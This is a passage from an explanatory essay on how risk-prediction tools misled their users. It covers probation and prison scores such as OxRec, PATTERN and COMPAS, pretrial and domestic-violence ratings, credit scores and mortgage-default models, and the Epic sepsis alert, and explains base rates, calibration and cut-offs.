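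Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the errors arose in the local software and did not involve the original developers. Fazel's team had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. Fazel also said that at most 3% of comparable groups have a severe mental illness, and rejected the complaint about Swedish data, saying the developers had adapted the model for the Netherlands.

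However, an average error can be small even when individual errors are large, if upward and downward errors cancel out. In the inspectors' simulation, the probability of any crime was too low for 75% of profiles, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high for the rest, by an average of 6.2. The net error is about 2 points, although profiles are off by about 5 on average. Fazel's figure may be a net average of this kind, or it may be lower because real people cluster in profiles where the errors are small. The probation service could find out by running the corrected model on its past cases. The inspectorate thought the data collected since 2018 would have been good enough to retrain OxRec, so they should also be good enough for this check.

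The inspectors did not study how far OxRec had influenced the advice or how courts had weighed it. They found references to its estimates in 97 published judgments, and officers' final assessments agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, but nobody knows how often officers would have reached the same view without it. The service's training material encouraged officers to defer to the model. A staff podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thought a "low" case was really "medium" could check whether the percentage was within a point or two of the boundary, and adjust the professional judgement accordingly. This was bad advice, because the percentage itself can be wrong by 15 points.

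In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary for justice expressed regret but wrote that nobody can reconstruct a probation officer's judgement after the fact, or tell whether a prosecutor or court would have decided differently. Three weeks later a new state secretary told parliament that there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably and wrongly received a heavier punishment because of these risk estimates (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). That answer is not very reassuring if such cases cannot be identified. It also leaves out labels that were too low, which in the simulation were about twice as common as labels that were too high. Any harm from the low labels would have fallen on victims of people whom the courts supervised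 too lightly.

The inspectors had warned the service and the ministry in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until February because it needed time to prepare new working arrangements, according to the government's answers in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). It intends to use the model again after further repairs. Among other things, it has to decide whether to keep neighbourhood and income as inputs, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards as likely stand-ins for race or nationality.

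### When "high" means 20%

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, Dutch officers also use a Canadian and American points scale called STATIC-99R, and there the inspectors found no coding errors. The difficulty is in the labels. According to the developers' documentation, they correspond to these probabilities of reoffending:

| STATIC-99R label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Low | up to 7.8% |
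| Moderate-low | 7.8% to 9.7% |
| Moderate-high | 9.7% to 19.6% |
| High | 19.6% or more |

A man with a 25% risk is "high" on this scale. On OxRec, the same percentage would be "medium" for violent crime and "low" for crime in general. The difference may be justified, since sexual offences are rarer and many people would accept more false alarms to prevent one. But the officer sees the points and the label, not the percentage, and may be using both tools in the same case.

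The STATIC-99R percentages may not apply in the Netherlands. Researchers tested the tool on Dutch offenders from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but they did not check whether the predicted percentages matched actual reoffending rates.

### Extra days for American prisoners

PATTERN, the tool that sorts American federal prisoners by risk, affects how soon they can go home. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes or activities. Prisoners whom PATTERN puts in the minimum or low category, and whose risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments, earn 5 days more, which adds up to about 60 extra days over a year.

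The Bureau of Prisons had already started scoring everyone in its custody when a review published in January 2021 found mistakes in how the items were scored, coded and specified. The bureau corrected typing errors in the scoring forms but kept the old item weights until a rebuilt version replaced them in April 2022. The National Institute of Justice gives this history in its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). In January 2022, Carrie Johnson of NPR reported in *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* that about 14,000 people had been put in the wrong risk category. Some would have missed credits they were entitled to, and others would have received credits they were not due. The figure does not measure how many people stayed in prison longer as a result.

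The rebuilt version still overpredicts the risk of reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. People in those groups are less likely to reoffend than white people with the same score on the scale for general reoffending. A Black man and a white man with 40 points are both placed in the medium category and lose the extra credits, although the Black man is on average less likely to reoffend. The reviewers had found almost the same pattern in the original data, so the rebuilding neither caused nor fixed the problem.

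In April 2022 the attorney general raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on this scale. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) explains that this made more prisoners eligible for the extra credits and narrowed the racial gaps in eligibility, except the gap between white and Hispanic women, which did not change. The department acknowledged that a new cut-off would not correct the predictions. A Black man with 40 points still gets the same label as a white man with the same score, even though the white man is more likely to reoffend.

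Part of the gap may arise because PATTERN counts any rearrest, including for drunk driving, or return to federal custody within three years as reoffending. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods can be arrested more often for the same behaviour. In 2023 the bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions. That measure might reduce the gap but would still depend on whom the police arrest.

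The 2024 review calls PATTERN "a strong and valid predictor", with AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. But in PATTERN's training data, most men with a "high" label for violence were false alarms. The reviewers also calculated scores for 5,157 women released in the 2019 fiscal year. Only 1.1% scored "high" for violence at their last assessment before release, but police rearrested 5.5% for violence in the next three years, so the label missed at least four out of five of the women rearrested for violence.

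### Why the two sides of the COMPAS dispute could both be right

PATTERN's scores correspond to different risks in different racial groups. The best-known dispute about reoffending scores is over COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe (now Equivant). Its flags indicated roughly the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants, but it still made very different mistakes about the two groups. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 by comparing him with a reference group. An 8 puts him in the eighth tenth of that group, counting from the least risky. It does not mean he has an 80% chance of reoffending.

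In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores they had obtained. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending within two years | 51% | 39% |
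| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, and among those who did, COMPAS missed white defendants more often. Northpointe's researchers replied that the last row was the relevant one, because a judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend. About 60% of flagged defendants reoffended, whatever their race. The researchers attributed the gap in false positive rates to the difference in base rates.

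The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how these quantities constrain one another. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. In a group of 1,000 people, 1,000 × *p* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags 1,000 × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the 1,000 × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives

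FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool misses 35% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). If half of the first group reoffend, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 43%. If 40% of the second group reoffend, the first factor, the odds of reoffending, falls to 0.667 and the false positive rate is 29%. People who don't reoffend are therefore about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group.

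To equalize the false positive rates by lowering the first group's to 29% while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it instead had the same false positive and false negative rates in both groups, a flagged person would have a 69% chance of reoffending in the first group and 60% in the second. Whenever base rates differ and a tool makes both kinds of mistake, it cannot have equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

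ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's were therefore compatible, but the identity also qualifies Northpointe's explanation slightly. In Broward County, the difference in base rates directly accounts for a factor of about 1.6 between the two false positive rates. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders, which contributes another factor of 1.4. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offsets some of this. When one group has higher scores overall, a single cut-off tends to produce a gap in the share of reoffenders flagged too, but another cut-off would have given a different split between these factors.

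There is no mathematical answer to which equality matters most. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is his chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge deciding whether to release someone has good reason to care about the PPV. The identity also does not justify errors this large, because a tool that better separated people who reoffend from those who don't could reduce them for both groups.

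It also takes the base rate as given, but that rate counts only recorded reoffending. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and even with equal PPVs for arrest, the PPV for actual crime would be lower among Black defendants. ProPublica's base rates were also too high, as Matias Barenstein explained in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), because the journalists had excluded people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had reoffended. Correcting this lowered the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but it lowered the PPV, which Northpointe had relied on in its defence.

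The Broward data link COMPAS scores to later arrests but not to judges' decisions, so they don't show how many people the scores harmed. *Machine Bias* describes one case in which a judge said what difference a score had made. Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal after stealing a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The judge saw that COMPAS rated him a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. At a later hearing, one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said that he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not had the score.

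### A violence flag that is usually wrong

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help American judges decide whether to release people before trial. The PSA gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, but for violence it gives only a yes-or-no flag. A person is flagged if they get at least four of seven possible points. For example, a man charged with a violent offence gets two points, and a previous conviction and another pending case add one each, so he reaches four and is flagged.

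Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Colin Doyle criticized the flag in a New York Times article, *The Problems With Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), because more than nine in ten of the people it marks are not arrested for a violent crime while they await trial. A tool designed purely for accuracy would flag nobody, as with Meehl and Rosen's army recruits.

Defenders of the PSA reply that the flag is meant to identify people whose risk of violence is much higher than other defendants', not people who will probably be violent. If, hypothetically, 1% of unflagged defendants and 8% of flagged ones commit a violent crime before trial, flagged defendants are eight times as likely to do so, and a judge would be foolish to ignore that. The known rates may also be too low, because they come from people whom judges released, and judges presumably detained some of the most dangerous. Some violent crimes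 also never lead to an arrest.

Both descriptions can be true of the same flag, but to a judge "eight times the risk" sounds like a reason for detention, while "a 92% chance of no violence" sounds like a reason for release. Under the cost rule for cut-offs, detaining everyone with an 8% risk makes sense only if failing to prevent a violent crime is at least 11.5 times as bad as jailing someone who would have committed none. Some people would accept that ratio for murder, but few would for a punch in a bar, and the flag covers both. If the judge orders a weekly phone call instead of detention, a false alarm does far less harm, and an 8% risk may easily justify the call. The judge needs the percentage to make this comparison, and a bare "yes" leaves it out.

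### The women VioGén rated low-risk

A tool can also do harm by reassuring people. Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set of questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the system rates the risk of further violence as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women with higher ratings get more protection.

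In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported to police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré describe her case in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), a New York Times investigation. They report that partners or former partners had killed 247 women after a VioGén assessment, and that in a judicial review of 98 such killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as low or negligible risk.

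It would be natural to conclude that the ratings are worthless, since more than half of the women who died were supposedly in little danger. But 83% of the women with active cases were in the two lowest categories, and killings are very rare compared with reports of abuse. According to the interior ministry, about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were later killed. Applying these proportions to 100,000 women gives a rough picture:

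| Rating | Women | Later killed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83,000 | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Medium or above | 17,000 | 13 | 1 in 1,300 |

A woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to die, but most of the deaths were in the lower-rated group because it was almost five times as large. The exact numbers are not very reliable because the table combines figures from different periods. The table probably also understates how well VioGén separates the groups, since police protection may have saved some women with higher ratings.

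With VioGén, the concern is misses rather than the false alarms seen with the PSA. Most people the PSA flags for violence commit none because violence is rare, and many of the women who die have low VioGén ratings because so many women have low ratings. These results don't prove that either tool ranks people badly, but they don't excuse the consequences. If officers treat a woman as safe because her rating is "low", they are mistaking lower relative risk for an assurance of safety. Satariano and Toll Pifarré report that officers accepted VioGén's rating about 95% of the time.

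VioGén was also built to predict repeated violence in general, and the men most likely to hit their partners again are not always the most likely to kill them. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for homicide. But even with a better scale, guarding every woman in the lower group would mean protecting about 4,900 women for each one who would otherwise die. The police can't fully protect all of them, but less intensive measures, such as regular calls and a new assessment whenever something changes, could be worthwhile at that level of risk.

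It is hard to show that a higher rating would have prevented a particular death. Hemid's rating might have been a mistake by the officer or the model, or a reasonable estimate for a woman who turned out to be a rare exception. In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which abolished the "negligible" category, so every woman who reports violence now has at least a "low" rating. The new label is less likely to give false reassurance, but the change also makes the "low" group larger, so many of the women who are killed will probably still be in it.

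## Why did lenders' default predictions and cut-offs fail?

A "low" rating from VioGén ranked a woman's risk below other women's without giving its size. A credit score similarly ranks borrowers without giving the size of their risk. The best-known American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, and people with higher scores are less likely to miss payments or go bankrupt in the next two years. Fair Isaac, which produces the score, bases it on a person's credit history, including late payments and outstanding debts, but not on income or savings. Many lenders approve or refuse applications largely on the score, the practice at issue in the European Union's SCHUFA judgment of 2023.

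### One score, two default rates

A credit model estimates each borrower's odds of default, and a formula turns the odds into points. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, give the industry's usual method, which is to take the logarithm of the odds, multiply it by one constant and add another. Suppose that on a lender's scale 600 points stand for odds of 10 to 1 that the borrower will repay, and every 40 points double those odds:

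score = 600 + 40 × log₂(odds of repaying / 10).

The constants come from past loans. If a recession then halves everyone's odds of repaying, the same scores go with much higher default rates.

| Score | Default rate in year 1 | Default rate in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 640 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 680 | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The ranking of borrowers hasn't changed, so neither has the AUC, but a borrower who scores 640 is now as likely to default as one who scored 600 before. If the lender earns $300 on each loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on each default, lending to a borrower with a score of 640 brings an average profit of $95 in the first year and a loss of $91 in the second. The break-even cut-off rises from 617 to 657.

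A recession can change the default rate at a given score, and so can a change in what else lenders check before they approve a loan.

### When lenders stopped asking questions

A bank that keeps a mortgage has good reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure and whether somebody has inflated the value of the house. It has less reason to check if it plans to sell the loan to investors who see only the credit score and a few other recorded facts. Selling pools of loans to investors in this way is called *securitization*. In the American subprime market, which served people with poor credit records, the share of new loans that lenders securitized grew from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

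Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that this change broke the models that investors and regulators relied on. A model fitted to older loans was based on how often people with a given score defaulted after a loan officer had weeded out some of the bad risks. When officers stopped weeding them out, people with the same score defaulted more often.

In the test described in the 2009 draft of the article, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to about 268,000 securitized subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the FICO score, the interest rate, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They then used the model to predict how many borrowers with later loans would default within two years.

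| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Borrowers seemed to be getting safer, judging by their recorded characteristics. Their average FICO score rose from 611 in 2001 to 636 in 2006, but the 2006 borrowers defaulted at more than four times the rate the model predicted.

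Falling house prices are an alternative explanation, and they account for much of the error in the last two years. The researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, which cut the shortfall for 2006 from 25.5 percentage points to 15.1. When they also gave it the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known, the shortfall fell to 6.1 points. State averages can hide much steeper local falls, so prices may explain some of the remainder too. But the model also predicted too few defaults among loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising.

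Two other results support the missing-checks explanation. For loans issued in 2006, the yearly refitted models underpredicted defaults by 20.1 points among borrowers with little documentation and by 9.8 points among those with full documentation, whose files left less for a loan officer to discover. The same method had an error of only about one point for low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off.

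Securitization cannot fully explain these failures. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested models on mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016. The models often predicted later defaults badly even after 2008, when the market for private mortgage securities had collapsed. Machine-learning models failed as well, so language models used as credit scorers may fail too. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how borrowers' characteristics at the time of the loan relate to their later outcomes. Training on loans from both good and bad years made logistic regression more stable but did little to help a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees.

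When a model predicts too few defaults, whoever holds the loan loses money. The borrower may also lose a home, a deposit and a good credit record over a loan that a better forecast would have stopped. Rajan and colleagues measured the error in predicted defaults, but not how many borrowers would have been better off without the loan. Predicting too many defaults leads lenders to refuse people who would have repaid. A lender that fitted its model to loans from 2006 and used it in a recovery would probably refuse many such people.

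### Why loans above the line did worse

Many American lenders treated a FICO score of 620 as a cut-off. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces the rule to research from the 1990s by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. They found that about half of all defaults came from borrowers with scores below 620. That figure is the cut-off's sensitivity, the share of defaults it catches. It doesn't show how likely a borrower below 620 was to default, which is the positive predictive value.

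In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used the credit-score cut-off of 620 as a natural experiment. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost identical to one with 619, and if anything slightly safer. But among securitized subprime loans with little documentation, borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders took less care over loans above the cut-off because investors bought them more readily. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a doubling of securitization was associated with about 20% more defaults.

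An invented example shows how careful checking below the cut-off could produce this pattern. Of 1,000 applicants with a score of 619, 150 would default if they got loans. A loan officer interviews all 1,000 and rejects 100, including 40 of the 150 who would default. Of the 900 who get loans, 110 (12.2%) default. Another 1,000 applicants have a score of 621. They all get loans without an interview, and 148 (14.8%) default.

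Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman agree that lenders checked applicants less carefully above a credit score of 620, but they disagree about why. They argue that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set 620 in their guidelines as the score below which applications needed closer scrutiny, and that lenders adopted it for their own decisions. Among loans of the type those two companies buy, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share that lenders sold did not, so a change in selling couldn't have caused those jumps.

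Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, and that the 620 rule mattered only for low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answered that reply. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), by three of the original authors, Keys, Seru and Vig, included loans that banks had kept. It found that securitization affected screening only for subprime loans with low documentation. Each explanation may be right about a different part of the market, but Bubb and Kaufman at least showed that a jump in defaults at a cut-off isn't enough to prove that securitization caused it.

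The dispute matters for policy. If lenders were careless because they could sell the loans, making them keep part of the risk should help, and a 2010 US law, the Dodd–Frank Act, adopted that remedy. If they were saving the cost of interviews where they expected to learn little, the jump in defaults at 620 might be the result of a sensible policy, and the remedy would do little to remove it. Under either explanation, 620 was not a safety line, and borrowers just above it defaulted more than those just below because lenders treated it as one.

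### How AAA securities failed

Investors in securitized mortgages usually bought a slice of a large pool. The riskiest slice absorbed the first losses, and the safest slices lost money only after the riskier ones had been wiped out. Rating agencies gave the safest slices their top grade, AAA, based on estimates of how many loans in the pool would default.

Small errors in the estimated default risk of individual loans can cause enormous errors in the estimated risk of a slice of the loan pool. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08%. If the true risk for each loan is 20%, the chance is 44%. A model that assumed 10% would be wrong by a factor of two about each loan and by a factor of more than 500 about the slice. In their draft, Rajan and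 colleagues found errors of more than a factor of two for the loans of 2004.

Even a perfectly calibrated 10% default risk for each loan is not enough to predict how often the top slice will fail, because defaults aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each loan has a 37% risk of default in a slump and a 7% risk otherwise. The average risk is still 10%, but the top slice now fails about 10% of the time, because it fails in nearly every slump.

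The agencies' worst errors involved collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which often pooled the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and divided the pool into new slices. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that Standard & Poor's gave AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

Ordinary AAA mortgage securities did much better than the CDOs, though still poorly for a top rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, another agency, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. But a downgrade isn't a default, and Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that privately issued AAA mortgage securities had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of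 2013.

The agencies could have demanded a larger cushion of lower slices where the loans were most doubtful. But Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relation between the size of the cushion and how badly their model underpredicted defaults in the pool. Investors' losses are well documented, and many people who had never bought a mortgage security lost jobs in the recession that followed, though the ratings were only one cause of that recession.

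### Noisier scores for people with thin files

A lender can correct for a rise in everyone's risk by moving its cut-off, but that doesn't work when, for some groups, the scores are worse at separating people who will repay from people who won't. Blattner and Nelson studied this problem using credit records from about 50 million Americans. Nobody can observe whether a refused mortgage applicant would have repaid the loan, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the next two years.

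The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a competitor of FICO, was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest. This is mainly because their credit files contain less useful information. The AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 among people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Fitting a separate model to each group hardly reduced the gap. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains that when a credit file is thin, a single late payment from years ago can lower the score disproportionately.

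Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending to estimate the effect of the noise. In the model, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. When the researchers made minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's, approvals rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from applicants whom lenders would have approved before if they had known the applicants' true risk. For low-income applicants, approvals rose by only 0.8 points, partly because the more precise scores also showed that some applicants were bad risks.

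These refusals are simulated, so they are weaker evidence of harm than a record of people wrongly turned down would be. But the likely harm to borrowers is serious. Someone who can't get a mortgage misses a chance to build wealth and a credit record that would make their next score more accurate.

Invented figures show why a different cut-off can't solve the problem. Each group contains 900 people who would repay and 100 who would default.

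| Scores and cut-off | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Precise scores | 80% | 20% |
| Noisy scores, same cut-off | 70% | 30% |
| Noisy scores, lower cut-off | 80% | 42% |
| Noisy scores, higher cut-off | 58% | 20% |

With the same cut-off, the lender refuses 90 more good borrowers in the noisy group. Lowering the cut-off helps them, but the lender also gives loans to 12 more people who will default. Raising it protects the lender but excludes 108 more people who would have repaid. No cut-off achieves the 80% and 20% in the first row.

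In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found the same trade-off in real credit files. With a single cut-off, people who would repay were about 6 percentage points less likely to pass if they lived in poorer areas. A lower cut-off for those areas could greatly reduce this gap, but would also let more future defaulters pass. Better models made the trade-off smaller. It isn't clear that American fair-lending law would allow separate cut-offs.

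A society could still reasonably choose a lower cut-off and accept more defaults so that more people in poor areas can borrow, but the borrowers who default would be among those who pay for it. Blattner suggests that banks lend to some people with low scores and see who repays. That would cost money at first, but it would produce the missing information, which moving the cut-off on existing scores can't do.

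### Scores after the payment pause

During the pandemic, credit files changed for reasons that had little to do with how risky people were. In March 2020 the US government paused payments on federal student loans, and the companies that collect them reported the loans as up to date. The average FICO score rose from 703 in 2019 to 716 in 2021. Some of the improvement was real, since many people used relief money to pay off debts. But lenders could no longer tell from the files which student borrowers would have struggled to pay, so some people who would have failed a lender's cut-off in 2019 now passed it.

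Student loan payments resumed in October 2023, but the government kept missed payments out of credit files for another year, and they began to appear in early 2025. *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that May, reported that the share of student debt at least 90 days late had jumped from under 1% to nearly 8% in one quarter. About 2.2 million borrowers saw their credit scores fall by more than 100 points. The national average score fell only from 717 to 715 in the year to April 2025, so a lender that watched the average would hardly have noticed.

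On the invented scale above, a 100-point drop means the odds of default have risen almost sixfold. Few of these borrowers can have become that much riskier in three months. Many were probably in difficulty already, in which case their old scores were too high and lenders had been taking risks they couldn't see. Others may have missed payments because they were confused about when and whom to pay after a break of more than three years. If so, their new scores may be too low, and they will pay higher interest or be refused loans they could have repaid.

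Repayment records can show which error is more common, but only slowly. Because credit scores predict two years ahead, the full results for loans made in early 2025 will not be available until early 2027.

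## What have hospital risk scores got wrong?

Doctors have only hours to treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Its early symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software to watch for it.

One of the most widely used programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems. Epic built the first version from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model turns vital signs, laboratory results, prescriptions and other data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses its own cut-off. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two Houston emergency departments that used a cut-off of 6. Once a patient's score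 reached 6, a doctor or nurse who opened the record got a pop-up warning.

The Epic sepsis score is easy to mistake for a percentage. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Epic, called the first version's output a "model-estimated probability" of sepsis in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) say in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 in the second version does not mean a 60% risk. They tested that version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, however high they set the cut-off.

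### The Michigan test

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test of the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical centre. The base rate of sepsis was 6.6%. With a cut-off of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a false positive rate of 17%, according to the figures collected by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, that means:

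| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). An alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis, from 1:14 to 1:7, whereas a flag in the invented hospital multiplied the odds of infection by eight. The model's AUC was 0.63, and the researchers also found that it was poorly calibrated.

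Bennett and colleagues had reported a much higher positive predictive value, 44%, at five Colorado hospitals with a cut-off of 5. But 18% of the hospitalizations they studied involved sepsis. Their figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would give a positive predictive value of about 20% at Michigan's base rate. So the difference in base rates explains more than half of the gap between 44% and 12%, and the rest arises because an alert was weaker evidence of sepsis at Michigan.

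The two sides also disagreed about what the model should predict. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, using billing codes to identify sepsis and dating its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

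Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also objected to the cut-off. It said that a cut-off of 6 would suit a rapid response team wanting to check many patients, and that a higher one would spare ordinary doctors and nurses some false alarms. That is true, but a higher cut-off would have missed even more cases, and changing the cut-off does not change the AUC. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These were about 7% of the patients with sepsis. To find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 6,900 hospitalizations, or 38 for each patient found.

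### Alerts that follow the doctor

When a doctor orders antibiotics, the first version's score goes up. The order predicts sepsis only because the doctor already suspects an infection, so the doctor may learn nothing new from the resulting alert, even if it is correct.

Michigan researchers later measured how the timing of the scores affected the AUC in a study of 77,000 hospitalized adults, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture.

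The Houston study, which covered 145,885 encounters in 2023, shows the same problem in the timing of alerts. Of the 7,183 patients with an alert, 31% had sepsis at some point during their stay, but only 7.6% developed it within six hours after the alert. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A hospital could therefore report about three alerts per true case if it counted sepsis at any point in the stay, or about thirteen if it counted only sepsis that developed within six hours after the alert.

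The first version also did worst where sepsis was most common. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, and Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each one. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. A higher base rate would normally make an alert more trustworthy, but the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis at the hospitals with the higher rate. Those hospitals also had sicker patients, including more with cancer, whose other illnesses can look like sepsis.

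### Alerts per case at two cut-offs

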